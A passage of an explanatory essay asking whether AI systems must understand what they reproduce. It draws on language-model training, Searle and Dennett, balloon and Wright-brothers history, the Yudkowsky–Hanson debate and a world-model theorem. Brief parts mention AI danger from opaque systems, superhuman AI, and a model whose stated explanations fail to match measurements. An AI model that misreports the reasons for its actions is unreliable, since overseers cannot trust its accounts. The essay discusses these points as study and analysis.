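# Whether an AI system must understand a phenomenon to reproduce it

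## What it means to understand a phenomenon and to reproduce it

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train further to work as an assistant. Language models now write condolences that people find compassionate and arguments that change people's minds. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what a model needs internally to do this. Some think it must represent whatever the text expresses, such as grief or a belief, while others think patterns in the text are enough.

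Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died on Tuesday and that she has twice picked up the phone to call him. The chatbot replies that the habit of calling someone outlives them, and asks what she had wanted to tell him. Readers who do not know where the reply came from rate it as compassionate. To write it, the chatbot may have needed to represent only that condolences tend to follow messages about a death. It may also have needed to represent that this woman is grieving, or that some replies would comfort her and others would hurt. At most, it might have needed a general account of how mourning works.

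Here, a system reproduces a phenomenon when its outputs pass a stated test for the real thing. The underlying theory is the set of causes or laws that generate the phenomenon. A surface regularity is a pattern in the outputs that one can copy or continue without representing those causes. Kepler, for example, described the paths of the planets without Newton's law of gravity.

### The builders and the system

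People often confuse the question of whether a system's builders need a theory of the phenomenon with whether the finished system must contain one.

A system and its builders can differ in whether they understand a phenomenon. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. The builders had a modest theory of what people know about ordering, eating and tipping, which they wrote down and gave to the program. Whether the program then understood anything became a famous dispute. With modern neural networks, the builders may have no such theory. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, remarked in 2018 that if simple rules existed for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. The networks learned the task even though their builders had no such rules, which leaves open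 what the networks contain. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), linguists who study language models, quote Hinton's remark as an example of a pessimism they reject. They think linguistic theory describes a good deal of what has formed inside the models, even though much of the community that develops them has drifted away from linguistics.

### How engineers train a language model

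Training starts with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. Engineers feed it text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p(next token, given the preceding tokens)

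Suppose the text runs "I am so sorry for your" and the next word is "loss". A network that gives this word a probability of 0.02 incurs a penalty of about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7. Gradient descent is the method for bringing the penalty down. For each parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

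new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) puts PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens.

Nobody in this process writes down anything about grief, but the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it doesn't restrict how the network computes them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the deflationary view that a language model is in effect a huge table of word counts, which records how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" and nothing more. Futrell and Mahowald answer that being trained on strings doesn't imply being able to represent only strings. Children learn language from sound, and nobody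 concludes that they can represent only sounds.

There is evidence that neural networks use both rote storage and much more structured mechanisms. Millière and Buckner point out that networks can memorise the labels of millions of items even when researchers assigned those labels at random, so that there is no rule to find. Evidence for more structured mechanisms comes from grokking, which researchers have studied mostly in small networks on arithmetic tasks. For a long stretch of training, the network seems only to memorise its examples. Then it abruptly begins to get unseen examples right, and its internal complexity typically falls as it does so. Next-token training is compatible with both kinds of mechanism, and one model can contain both.

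Post-training changes what the model is trained to produce. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) describes a method in which human testers give feedback on the model's replies and engineers adjust the model towards the replies that people prefer. They usually do this by fitting a second network to predict the testers' judgments. For recent models, engineers also reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Pretraining, the stage of plain text prediction, pulls the model towards whatever people have written in situations like the bereaved woman's, including clumsy and cold replies, while post-training pulls it towards replies that raters liked. A high score for compassion is therefore close to what the training selected for. Like the loss, a rater's preference applies to the output, not to how the model produced it.

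### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" covers several things, and a system could have some without the others. Suppose Ana has cancelled dinner with Ben for the third time, and Ben texts back "Fine." A system has to write Ana's next message.

An AI system could copy surface regularities in text. People who cancel plans and get a one-word reply often write "I'm so sorry, let me make it up to you", and the system can continue this pattern without representing anger internally.

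An AI system could track the hidden state with an internal variable that corresponds to Ben's anger. The variable rises at the third cancellation, stays high while Ben changes the subject, and drops when he starts joking again. A curt text and a week of silence move it in the same direction, even though they share no words.

A causal model predicts the effects of an intervention as well as which things tend to occur together. People send flowers to friends they have offended, so flowers and anger often occur together. If Ana has offended Ben, a system that has only this correlation would take flowers as a sign that he is angry, and might predict that sending them would make him angrier. A system with a causal model would predict either that the flowers would calm him or that they would annoy him further because he wanted an explanation.

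Finally, the system might be able to state the theory that Ben is angry because he believes Ana could have come and chose not to, and that this kind of anger fades when the belief changes.

These grades do not follow a strict order. Many people handle an angry friend well but could not explain how, and a psychology textbook can contain the theory without being able to handle anyone. Futrell and Mahowald make this point about grammar. Critics had tested language models by asking them to pretend that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald were not sure how to answer it themselves. They do not think that having learned grammar requires the ability to make such explicit judgments, and they add that a model may use quite different mechanisms to answer questions about language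 than to produce it.

Beckmann and Queloz instead distinguish three kinds of understanding. On their account, a network has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites the many appearances of a thing, state-of-the-world understanding when it links features into facts and updates them, and principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces a store of memorised facts. The first two are close to tracking a hidden state. The third may amount to more, though the mechanism need not cover interventions and the model need not be able to put it into words.

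A team at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at pictures of it. A feature that merely correlated with the bridge would behave the same way, so the team intervened by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature plays a causal role inside Claude, but not that Claude has a causal model of bridges, which would have to correctly predict what happens if a cable snaps.

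None of the four grades includes felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that one could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. Whether a chatbot represents the bereaved woman's sorrow is a separate question from whether it feels sorrow for her.

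### Three tests of reproduction

The test of success must also be defined carefully. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. He predicted that an average interrogator would have less than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Blind ratings of compassion are a similar test, since a reply succeeds if judges take it for real compassion.

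Another test, which sounds stricter, is whether the output has the same effect on people as the phenomenon it reproduces, such as making a lonely reader feel less alone. This test can require less of the system, because the effect takes place in the reader. Frankish, a philosopher of mind, argues that language models have no desire to comfort or inform anyone and are only playing a "chat game", in which the aim is to produce replies that count as cooperative by human standards. He grants that their words may still bring comfort. A printed sympathy card may also comfort the person who opens it, even though it represents nothing about that person.

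The third test is whether the performance holds up in new situations. Suppose the woman adds that her father used to beat her and that she mostly feels relief. The standard condolence would now do harm. New situations matter because a system might otherwise succeed by retrieving stored answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up a prepared answer to everything a judge could type. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. Nobody could build it, because it would have to store too many answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones would still outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. A real system that copes with a wide range of new messages must therefore use a method that needs less storage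 than lookup, though this does not establish which method.

Four grades and three tests give twelve versions of the question "does it need to understand?", and the answer is not the same for all of them. The sympathy card shows that a system can comfort someone without tracking the reader's state, at least on a single occasion that someone else has chosen as suitable. The same card would not comfort the woman after the news about the beatings. A reply that still worked then must depend on more of what she has written, and tracking her state is one obvious way to do this. The system could do all of this without being able to state a theory of grief.

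The answer also depends on what a mental state is. Frankish distinguishes deep theories, on which a belief is an internal state that represents the world and drives behaviour, from shallow ones, on which a belief is just a disposition to respond appropriately across many situations. To try out the shallow view, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and kept to that answer through indirect questions, such as where a reader called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author was married. In another trial it answered Paris. If the shallow theory is right, a system that passes a broad enough test in new situations has the belief by definition, and the necessity claim is true but trivial. The four grades concern what is inside the system, so the question remains open for them.

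### Searle and Dennett

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), a paper about Schank's restaurant programs, gives the best-known argument that perfect reproduction could occur without understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions. Searle follows the rules and passes out answers that no one can tell from a native speaker's, but still has no idea that the story concerns a hamburger. Since a computer running the program has nothing that Searle lacks, Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. The main reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that a person could memorise the rulebook and work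 outdoors, and would then be the entire system but still not know the word for hamburger. Defenders of the reply respond that if someone asks in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the answer will not be about Searle's breakfast, so any mind that understands the conversation would not be Searle's. Searle says little about the rulebook, which matters for the question of what a successful system must contain. Rules good enough to answer any question about the story would presumably have to keep track, in some form, of whether the man ate the hamburger. Even if Searle is right that nothing in the room grasps meaning, the rulebook could still track hidden states or even encode a causal model.

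Daniel Dennett argued from evolution that there can be "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produced superbly designed organisms without understanding what it was doing, and Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. The New York Review of Books summarised Dennett's position as the view that organisms do most of what keeps them alive without understanding it. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett applied the idea to people, saying that we send children to university on the assumption that comprehension is the source of competence, when in fact it is an effect of many competences together. In *Competence without comprehension*, a review of Dennett's 2017 book, the philosopher Papineau objects that Dennett carries this too far, since most social scientists accept that advanced human culture depends on people understanding which means lead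 to which ends. This is a strong objection to Dennett's account of human history, but weaker evidence that understanding is required, because what people made through understanding could also be made in other ways. Bacteria have simple competences without understanding, so the remaining disagreement is about complicated ones.

### When explanation and success come apart

Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on the ability to state the theory. Claude Opus 4.5 was used to improve a computer system's performance in repeated rounds, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round the model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about the bottleneck, chose a change and saw the result. One task was to speed up small benchmark programs by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code.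 The model's changes helped 72 percent of the time, but its hypotheses matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. On one benchmark, its explanation was that the change would reduce cache misses, which are failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed flat.

The pattern reversed in the other task, which was to choose training settings for a small image-recognition network. The model's hypotheses matched the measurements 90 percent of the time, but its changes helped 60 percent of the time. Once, it correctly diagnosed that a new optimisation method had made training unstable, then chose a remedy that left the network's error measure at 1.17, up from 0.77.

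The percentages deserve little weight. The image-recognition figures may come from a single run of ten rounds, which would make them nine matches and six improvements. In a side experiment on the compiler task, the success rate was only 20 to 33 percent. The scoring also counted a hypothesis as a match if the predicted measurement changed for an unrelated reason, and as a miss if the instruments could not detect the true mechanism. The individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. They show that a model can act well on a wrong explanation of why the action works, or give the right explanation and still act badly.

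### What would refute or establish a necessity claim

"Reproducing compassion requires understanding grief" is a universal claim. It means that every system that passes test T for phenomenon P has grade G of understanding of P, so a single system that passes T and lacks G refutes it. Chacón Sartori uses this logic to answer the complaint that two tasks cannot establish a general pattern. The complaint is correct, but two tasks can still refute the general assumption that a coherent explanation is reliable.

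The counterexample must clearly show that a system reproduces a phenomenon and that it doesn't understand it, and the lack of understanding is usually harder to show. Anyone can inspect a sympathy card completely and see that it contains no model of the reader, but a network with hundreds of billions of parameters is much harder to inspect. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong reason for a speed-up, it may still have had useful information about compilers that didn't appear in its explanation.

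Evidence that reproducing a phenomenon requires understanding it is weaker than it looks. Suppose researchers find a well-organised representation of grief in a successful chatbot. This chatbot has both the performance and the understanding, but we would expect some systems to have both whether or not the first requires the second. A good cook may know a lot of chemistry, but it does not follow that cooking requires it. If suppressing the representation made the replies worse, that would show that this chatbot depends on it, but another chatbot might manage without it. If researchers kept finding such representations in one model after another, they would have good reason to think that training tends to produce them. That would help them predict what the next model will contain, but it would not show that the representations are necessary.

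An argument that understanding is necessary for reproduction must cover every system of the relevant kind, including those nobody has built. One of these is Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that looks up its replies in a table. Lookup always works if storage is unlimited and conversations have limited length, so a proof would have to restrict the memory, require success in more situations than any table could hold, or use some other premise that rules out the table.

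The claim that builders need a theory has the same logical form and is easier to test. It is hard to determine whether a network lacks a representation, but historians can often tell from engineers' notebooks, patents and letters what the makers of a working machine knew and what they had wrong.

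## Flight and intelligence: building without a theory

### The Montgolfier balloons

In November 1782 Joseph Montgolfier, whose family made paper in southern France, burned paper under a small silk bag and watched the bag rise to the ceiling. A year later a balloon he built with his brother Étienne carried two men over Paris. It flew because air expands as it warms. A bag of hot air weighs less than the cold air it displaces, so the surrounding air pushes it up.

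The Montgolfier brothers seem to have thought that an unknown gas released with the smoke lifted their balloons, though popular histories say they credited the smoke itself. According to Rosenband (2018), in *Balloons*, Joseph apparently believed that heating caused a chemical change that produced an especially light gas. This belief affected what they burned. Guinness World Records' *How did burning shoes and flying sheep lead to the first hot-air balloon?* (2026) describes how the brothers looked for the fuels that gave off the most gas and settled on damp straw and wool. By the time they flew a balloon for the court at Versailles, they had added spoiled meat and old shoes, which seemed to help. People still spoke of "Montgolfiers' gas" until 1785, when the physicist de Saussure proved that hot air lifted the balloons, according to Wonders of World Aviation.

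Saclolo and Tou (2023), in *Things Certain and Uncertain*, give the brothers more credit. They think the Montgolfiers understood that heated air is less dense, and they quote a calculation that a Paris newspaper reported in 1783:

2,156 pounds of displaced air − 1,078 pounds of gas − 500 pounds of balloon = 578 pounds of lift

This is good evidence that the brothers understood buoyancy. It doesn't show what they thought was in the bag, because the calculation is the same for hot air and for a new gas. The figure for the gas is also doubtful. Air has to reach roughly 300°C before it weighs half as much as cold air, and at that temperature the balloon's paper lining would have caught fire. But air at about 100°C was enough to lift the 500 pounds, so the balloon could fly even if the brothers were badly wrong about the gas.

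Jacques Charles, a Paris lecturer in physics, was also wrong about how the Montgolfiers' balloon worked, but he still built one that flew. When he heard of their first public flight, he assumed they had used hydrogen, since he knew of no other gas lighter than air. He set out to repeat the feat and had a hydrogen balloon in the air within three months. Distillations' *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air* dates Charles's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its temperature, to 1787, four years after hot-air and hydrogen balloons had carried people.

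### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, started from much better knowledge. To design their gliders they used the accepted formula for the lift of a wing, which *The Wright Story* sets out term by term:

lift = C × k × S × V²

S is the area of the wing and V is its speed through the air. C, the lift coefficient, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took it from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The last term, k, is the pressure of moving air on a flat surface. The English engineer John Smeaton worked it out in the eighteenth century to design better windmills. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* notes that it had been in general use for nearly a century and a half.

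NASA reports that, by the Wright brothers' own measurements, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift the formula predicted. The brothers suspected both Lilienthal's tables and Smeaton's number, but in flight they could measure only the product of the two, so the shortfall could have come from either.

They separated the two with a balance made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire, which they placed in a homemade wind tunnel. It set the lift of a small model wing against the drag of flat plates in the same wind. NASA's *Lift Balance* goes through the algebra. When the balance comes to rest, the angle a on its dial satisfies

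sin a = (k × V² × model area × C) / (k × V² × plate area)

Smeaton's number and the wind speed appear on both sides of the fraction and cancel, which leaves

C = sin a × plate area / model area

The plates had an area of 8 square inches, and most of the models had an area of 6 square inches. For those models, a reading of 45 degrees would mean a lift coefficient of 0.71 × 8/6, or about 0.94, whatever the true value of k.

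The brothers tested 38 model wings in the tunnel at many angles. By mid-December 1901, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had found to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. Smeaton's number was wrong. The accepted value was 0.005, but the Wrights' experiments pointed to about 0.0033. That correction lowers the predicted lift by a third, but the actual lift had been two thirds below the prediction. Much of the remaining gap came from the shape of the wings, since Lilienthal had measured a longer, narrower wing than the Wrights had built.

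Whether the Wrights had a theory of lift depends on what counts as a theory. In the terms used earlier, they had a causal model but not the underlying theory. With a formula and a table of measurements, they could predict how much lift a given wing would produce and what would happen if they changed its curve or angle, but they could not explain why a wing lifts at all. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed the mathematical account that derives lift from the circulation of air around the wing between 1902 and 1906, and the Wrights flew in December 1903 without it. The Montgolfiers understood less about their balloons. They knew why a light gas rises but not what made theirs light, so they had no good way to tell useful fuels from poor ones such as old shoes.

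### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had long warned of the technology's dangers, used flight to argue that builders do need to understand what they are trying to reproduce. His blog post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" made the argument during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

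Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the networks work. The man then suggested copying the brain. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that "birds magically fly". The builder needs a concept of aerodynamic lift, which explains how something could fly without being much like a bird.

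The post then lists five plans for building AI: buying as much computing power as the brain has and running the best neural network algorithms on it, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet, programming in a huge number of common-sense facts, duplicating the brain part by part, and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. In Yudkowsky's view, all five are ways to convince yourself that you can build an intelligence without knowing how intelligence works. He conceded that duplicating the brain or evolving an AI would eventually succeed, but did not concede this for neural networks. He added that evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon.

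He said that building without understanding was slow and miserable, not that it was impossible. He also said that people who tried it had no right to promise success and could not predict whether the result would be any good for anyone. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised a great many facts about acids and never made gold, while later chemists with a theory found the work much easier.

The alchemists and the Montgolfiers both worked from bad theories of matter, but only the Montgolfiers succeeded. One difference is that balloon makers could see when one bag lifted a little better than the last and keep improving it, even if they were wrong about why it lifted. No alchemist's recipe produced even a little gold, so the alchemists had nothing to improve on. Training a neural network is more like building balloons, because the loss gives a score for every small change. Yudkowsky's argument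 is strongest for problems where failed attempts all look alike, and in 2008 it was reasonable to think intelligence was one of them.

Hanson doubted that there was much to understand. He replied that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that mastering them requires mastering the details. He added that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

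In neighbouring posts, Hanson described the disagreement in terms of architecture, meaning a system's few most basic features, and content, meaning its many small, separable parts. He thought AI would improve mainly by accumulating content. Twenty deep insights about architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, but he thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He praised Cyc, a project that encoded common-sense knowledge for computers to reason with. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

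Neither forecast has held up well, though each man was right about something. Engineers built modern AI with large computers and neural networks, a plan Yudkowsky had given no credit. They did so by feeding enormous amounts of data into a fairly simple architecture, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. But Hanson had also insisted that any successful system would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows. Pretraining on text gives a system that knowledge without anyone having to encode the facts one at a time.

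### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. On the book's website, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* answers a reader who asks how people could build such a thing when they don't understand intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that progress so far has not required much understanding. Gradient descent does not need it, and neither did natural selection. They write that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice", but that the idea that it is necessary "doesn't hold water".

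Yudkowsky had already granted in 2008 that evolution could produce intelligence blindly. The new part of his answer concerns gradient descent and cost. In 2008 he could treat understanding as the practical route, because a blind method that works only on a computer the size of the Moon is no use to anybody. By 2025 companies had got a long way with a blind method on computers they could afford. His view of the danger stayed the same. In 2008 he told the man that an AI its maker didn't understand might, for all the maker knew, "go out and slaughter orphans". Affordable blind methods are a reason for more worry, because nobody has to understand intelligence before building the machine.

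The argument from natural selection has five steps:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
2. Natural selection does not understand anything.
3. So a process can produce intelligence without anyone understanding intelligence.
4. Gradient descent is a process of the same kind, because it improves a score by small changes and nobody has to know why the changes work.
5. So engineers can produce intelligence by gradient descent without understanding it.

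The first three steps are sound, and they refute the claim that producing intelligence always requires understanding it. But they show only that producing it without understanding is possible. Natural selection took more than half a billion years and an immense number of animals to get from the first nervous systems to people, so an engineer with ten years and one data centre cannot infer much from its success. That one success may also have been lucky. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, cite Hanson's argument that evolving a nervous system may take a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most planets with life. We would see a success however rare it was, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result.

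The argument depends on its fourth step, and selection and gradient descent differ in two important ways. First, selection tries random variants and keeps those that leave more offspring, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help. For a network the size of PaLM 2, testing each parameter separately would take 340 billion trials for a single step, but calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Second, engineers train networks on text written by intelligent people, which evolution did not have. Both differences help explain why gradient descent has been so much faster. The second also weakens the analogy, because a process that learns to continue human text might produce something other than what selection produced.

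The results are now better evidence for the conclusion than the analogy is. Trained networks hold conversations and write working software, and their builders could not have written down the rules for either. But the reader had asked about superhuman AI, and natural selection has produced only human-level intelligence. The argument therefore also needs the premise that training does not stall at the human level. Chess and Go support that premise, because networks trained by gradient descent beat every human player at both. Both games have exact rules and a clear winner, so they are weaker evidence about activities that lack these.

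### Intelligibility and the pace of progress

Salamon and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, proposed turning the disagreement about understanding into forecasts. Their central quantity, which they call the intelligibility of intelligence, is high if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to design an efficient general intelligence. It is low if the design needs a separate solution for each kind of problem. The positions they describe range from that of the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins" and a fraction of a Manhattan Project, to that of psychologists who regard the mind as a Swiss army knife of separate tools.

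The table compares their forecasts with the way language models have developed.

| | If intelligence is intelligible | If it is not | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or an accumulation of tricks | Mostly more hardware and data for a few general designs |
| Pace | Sudden, with little warning | Gradual | Fast, but over years and through many successive models |
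| Method | Design from principles | Copying the brain's tricks, because evolution's search costs too much to repeat | A costly automatic search by gradient descent |
| Transparency | Possibly clear enough to demonstrate safety | A black box, too complicated for proofs or advance control | A black box |

The forecasts that AI would be built from designs people couldn't understand were more accurate, especially about how opaque the systems would be. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models, was important and could be seen as the conceptual breakthrough, but performance kept rising for years afterwards as engineers made the networks larger and trained them on more text.

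Salamon and colleagues had leaned weakly the other way, partly because brain size correlates with intelligence, among humans and across species. If intelligence were a collection of special tricks, they argued, adding more brain should not help, just as no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second half. They also noted that complex learning had evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is fairly easy to invent.

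Their evidence about size carried over well to neural networks, since larger networks did turn out to be more capable, but the expected transparency did not follow. "Intelligible" can describe either the method that produces an intelligence or the intelligence itself. The method for training a language model is simple enough to fit on a few pages, but it produces hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read. Evidence that intelligence is easy to produce is therefore not evidence that the builders will understand what they have produced.

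### Predicting where the product will fail

Builders who lack a theory can still have good empirical rules. Since about 2020, AI engineers have used fitted curves to predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the computing power. Like the Wrights' lift formula, these curves are empirical. They are accurate enough for planning expensive projects, but they do not explain why the loss falls as it does.

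A rule drawn from measurements without a theory is reliable only under conditions like those in which the measurements were made, and the rule doesn't specify where those conditions end. Smeaton's coefficient had been wrong for generations before the Wrights noticed, when their glider produced less lift than they had calculated. They could learn this way without much danger because a glider with too little lift lands early.

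A theory sometimes lets people predict what will go wrong, and why, before anyone takes off. In 1785 Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, one of the first two men to fly free in a balloon, set out to cross the English Channel in a craft that combined a hydrogen balloon with a hot-air balloon. Chemists already called hydrogen "inflammable air", and people warned him about putting it near a fire. He replied that the brazier was far enough from the gas. The balloon caught fire soon after take-off, and he and his passenger died.

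Engineers use scaling curves to predict a language model's loss, which is its average prediction error over a vast amount of text. That average can improve while particular answers get worse. Engineers may forecast the next model's loss closely and still not know how it will reply to a bereaved woman who mentions that her father used to beat her. They can test that message and thousands of others before release, but they have no theory for predicting which untested messages will get bad replies.

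## Whether success proves that a system has a model of the world

Engineers can build a language model without a theory of grief or physics, but the finished model may still have to contain one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a similar claim, based on what predicting text requires. Later, a team at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about what a system needs in order to reach goals.

### Predicting a writer and being one

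People often assume that a network trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting what a writer will put next can be much harder than being the writer. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's language models.)

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Suppose a line reads "8051, 83, 97", with the smaller prime first. Whoever made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes seconds. A model that works from left to right has to predict 83 after processing 8051. If it has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next, it can spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, and its loss on that number is ln 21, or about 3.0. If it can factor 8051, it can give 83 a probability close to 1, for a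 loss close to zero. With bigger primes, the predictor's task becomes far harder than the writer's. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting the section well requires predicting what happened. People also make mistakes when they talk, and a good predictor has to anticipate them. An actress can correctly guess which mistakes a character will make without being as error-prone as the character. Yudkowsky borrows OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's line that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

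A standard piece of mathematics gives the argument its force. The average loss of any predictor is the sum of two parts:

average loss = unpredictability of the text + gap between the model's probabilities and the best possible ones

Training can't reduce the first part, which depends only on the text. The second part reaches zero only when no predictor could give better probabilities from the same words. A model that reached zero would have to predict different next messages from the bereaved woman depending on whether she felt grief or relief, wherever the two lead to different words and her earlier messages give some sign of which she feels.

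### What an imperfect predictor needs

No real model has closed the gap, and the main replies to Yudkowsky depend on this. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that training on human text does not limit a system to human-level ability, but thought Yudkowsky had argued for it badly. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also constantly predict sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet, because some of what people see comes from particle colliders. In Kulveit's view, the useful comparison is between how brains and networks use their limited computation.

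Kulveit added that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what its training signal would reward. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, but they still can't do it. Similarly, there is little reason to expect a limited predictor to model a person's random slips, though the simplest way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task.

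Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who chooses at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained system also wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its abilities from the difficulty of perfect play.

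The same applies to the list of primes. If one token in a million on the web were the first prime in such a line, learning to factor would lower a model's average loss by about 0.000003. A network of limited size can lower its loss far more by learning other things. Feelings and beliefs affect the wording of a large share of everything people write, so even a crude way of tracking them could lower the loss noticeably. The argument from prediction is therefore a good reason to expect language models to track hidden states to some extent, and researchers have looked for representations of emotion inside one. The argument doesn't prove that a particular model has such representations, because a model can do well on average and still lack any given piece of knowledge.

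Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss does not settle this. For example, a model forecasting how a news story will end could predict the ending directly, or it could predict the words of a person who reasons step by step to an ending. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people have already worked out. Those steps lead to correct conclusions for the model for the same reason that they do for people.

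One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because companies had stopped training models on human text alone. Post-training does change what models are trained to do, so Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to pretraining.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Researchers who build robots and game-playing systems have argued over a similar question for decades. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can keep looking at it. Two decades earlier Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But they proved only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each situation in a fixed way, which is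 true even of a controller that always does the same thing.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. An agent here is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions. A gate that is either open or closed illustrates the theorem. The agent can push or pull it. The hinge is stiff, so pushing the closed gate opens it only 70 percent of the time, while pulling the open gate always closes it. Pushing an open gate or pulling a closed one changes nothing.

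The gate is an example of a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Richens and colleagues assume that the process is fully observed, which means that the agent always sees the true state. They also assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

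The agent follows a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. "Open the gate, then close it, then open it again" has a depth of three. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can repair it, and the agent succeeds if it completes either one.

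Competence means coming close enough to the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a regret bound:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. The bound concerns only performance, so it applies to agents of any design, trained by any method.

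Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability in its environment. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate satisfies

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

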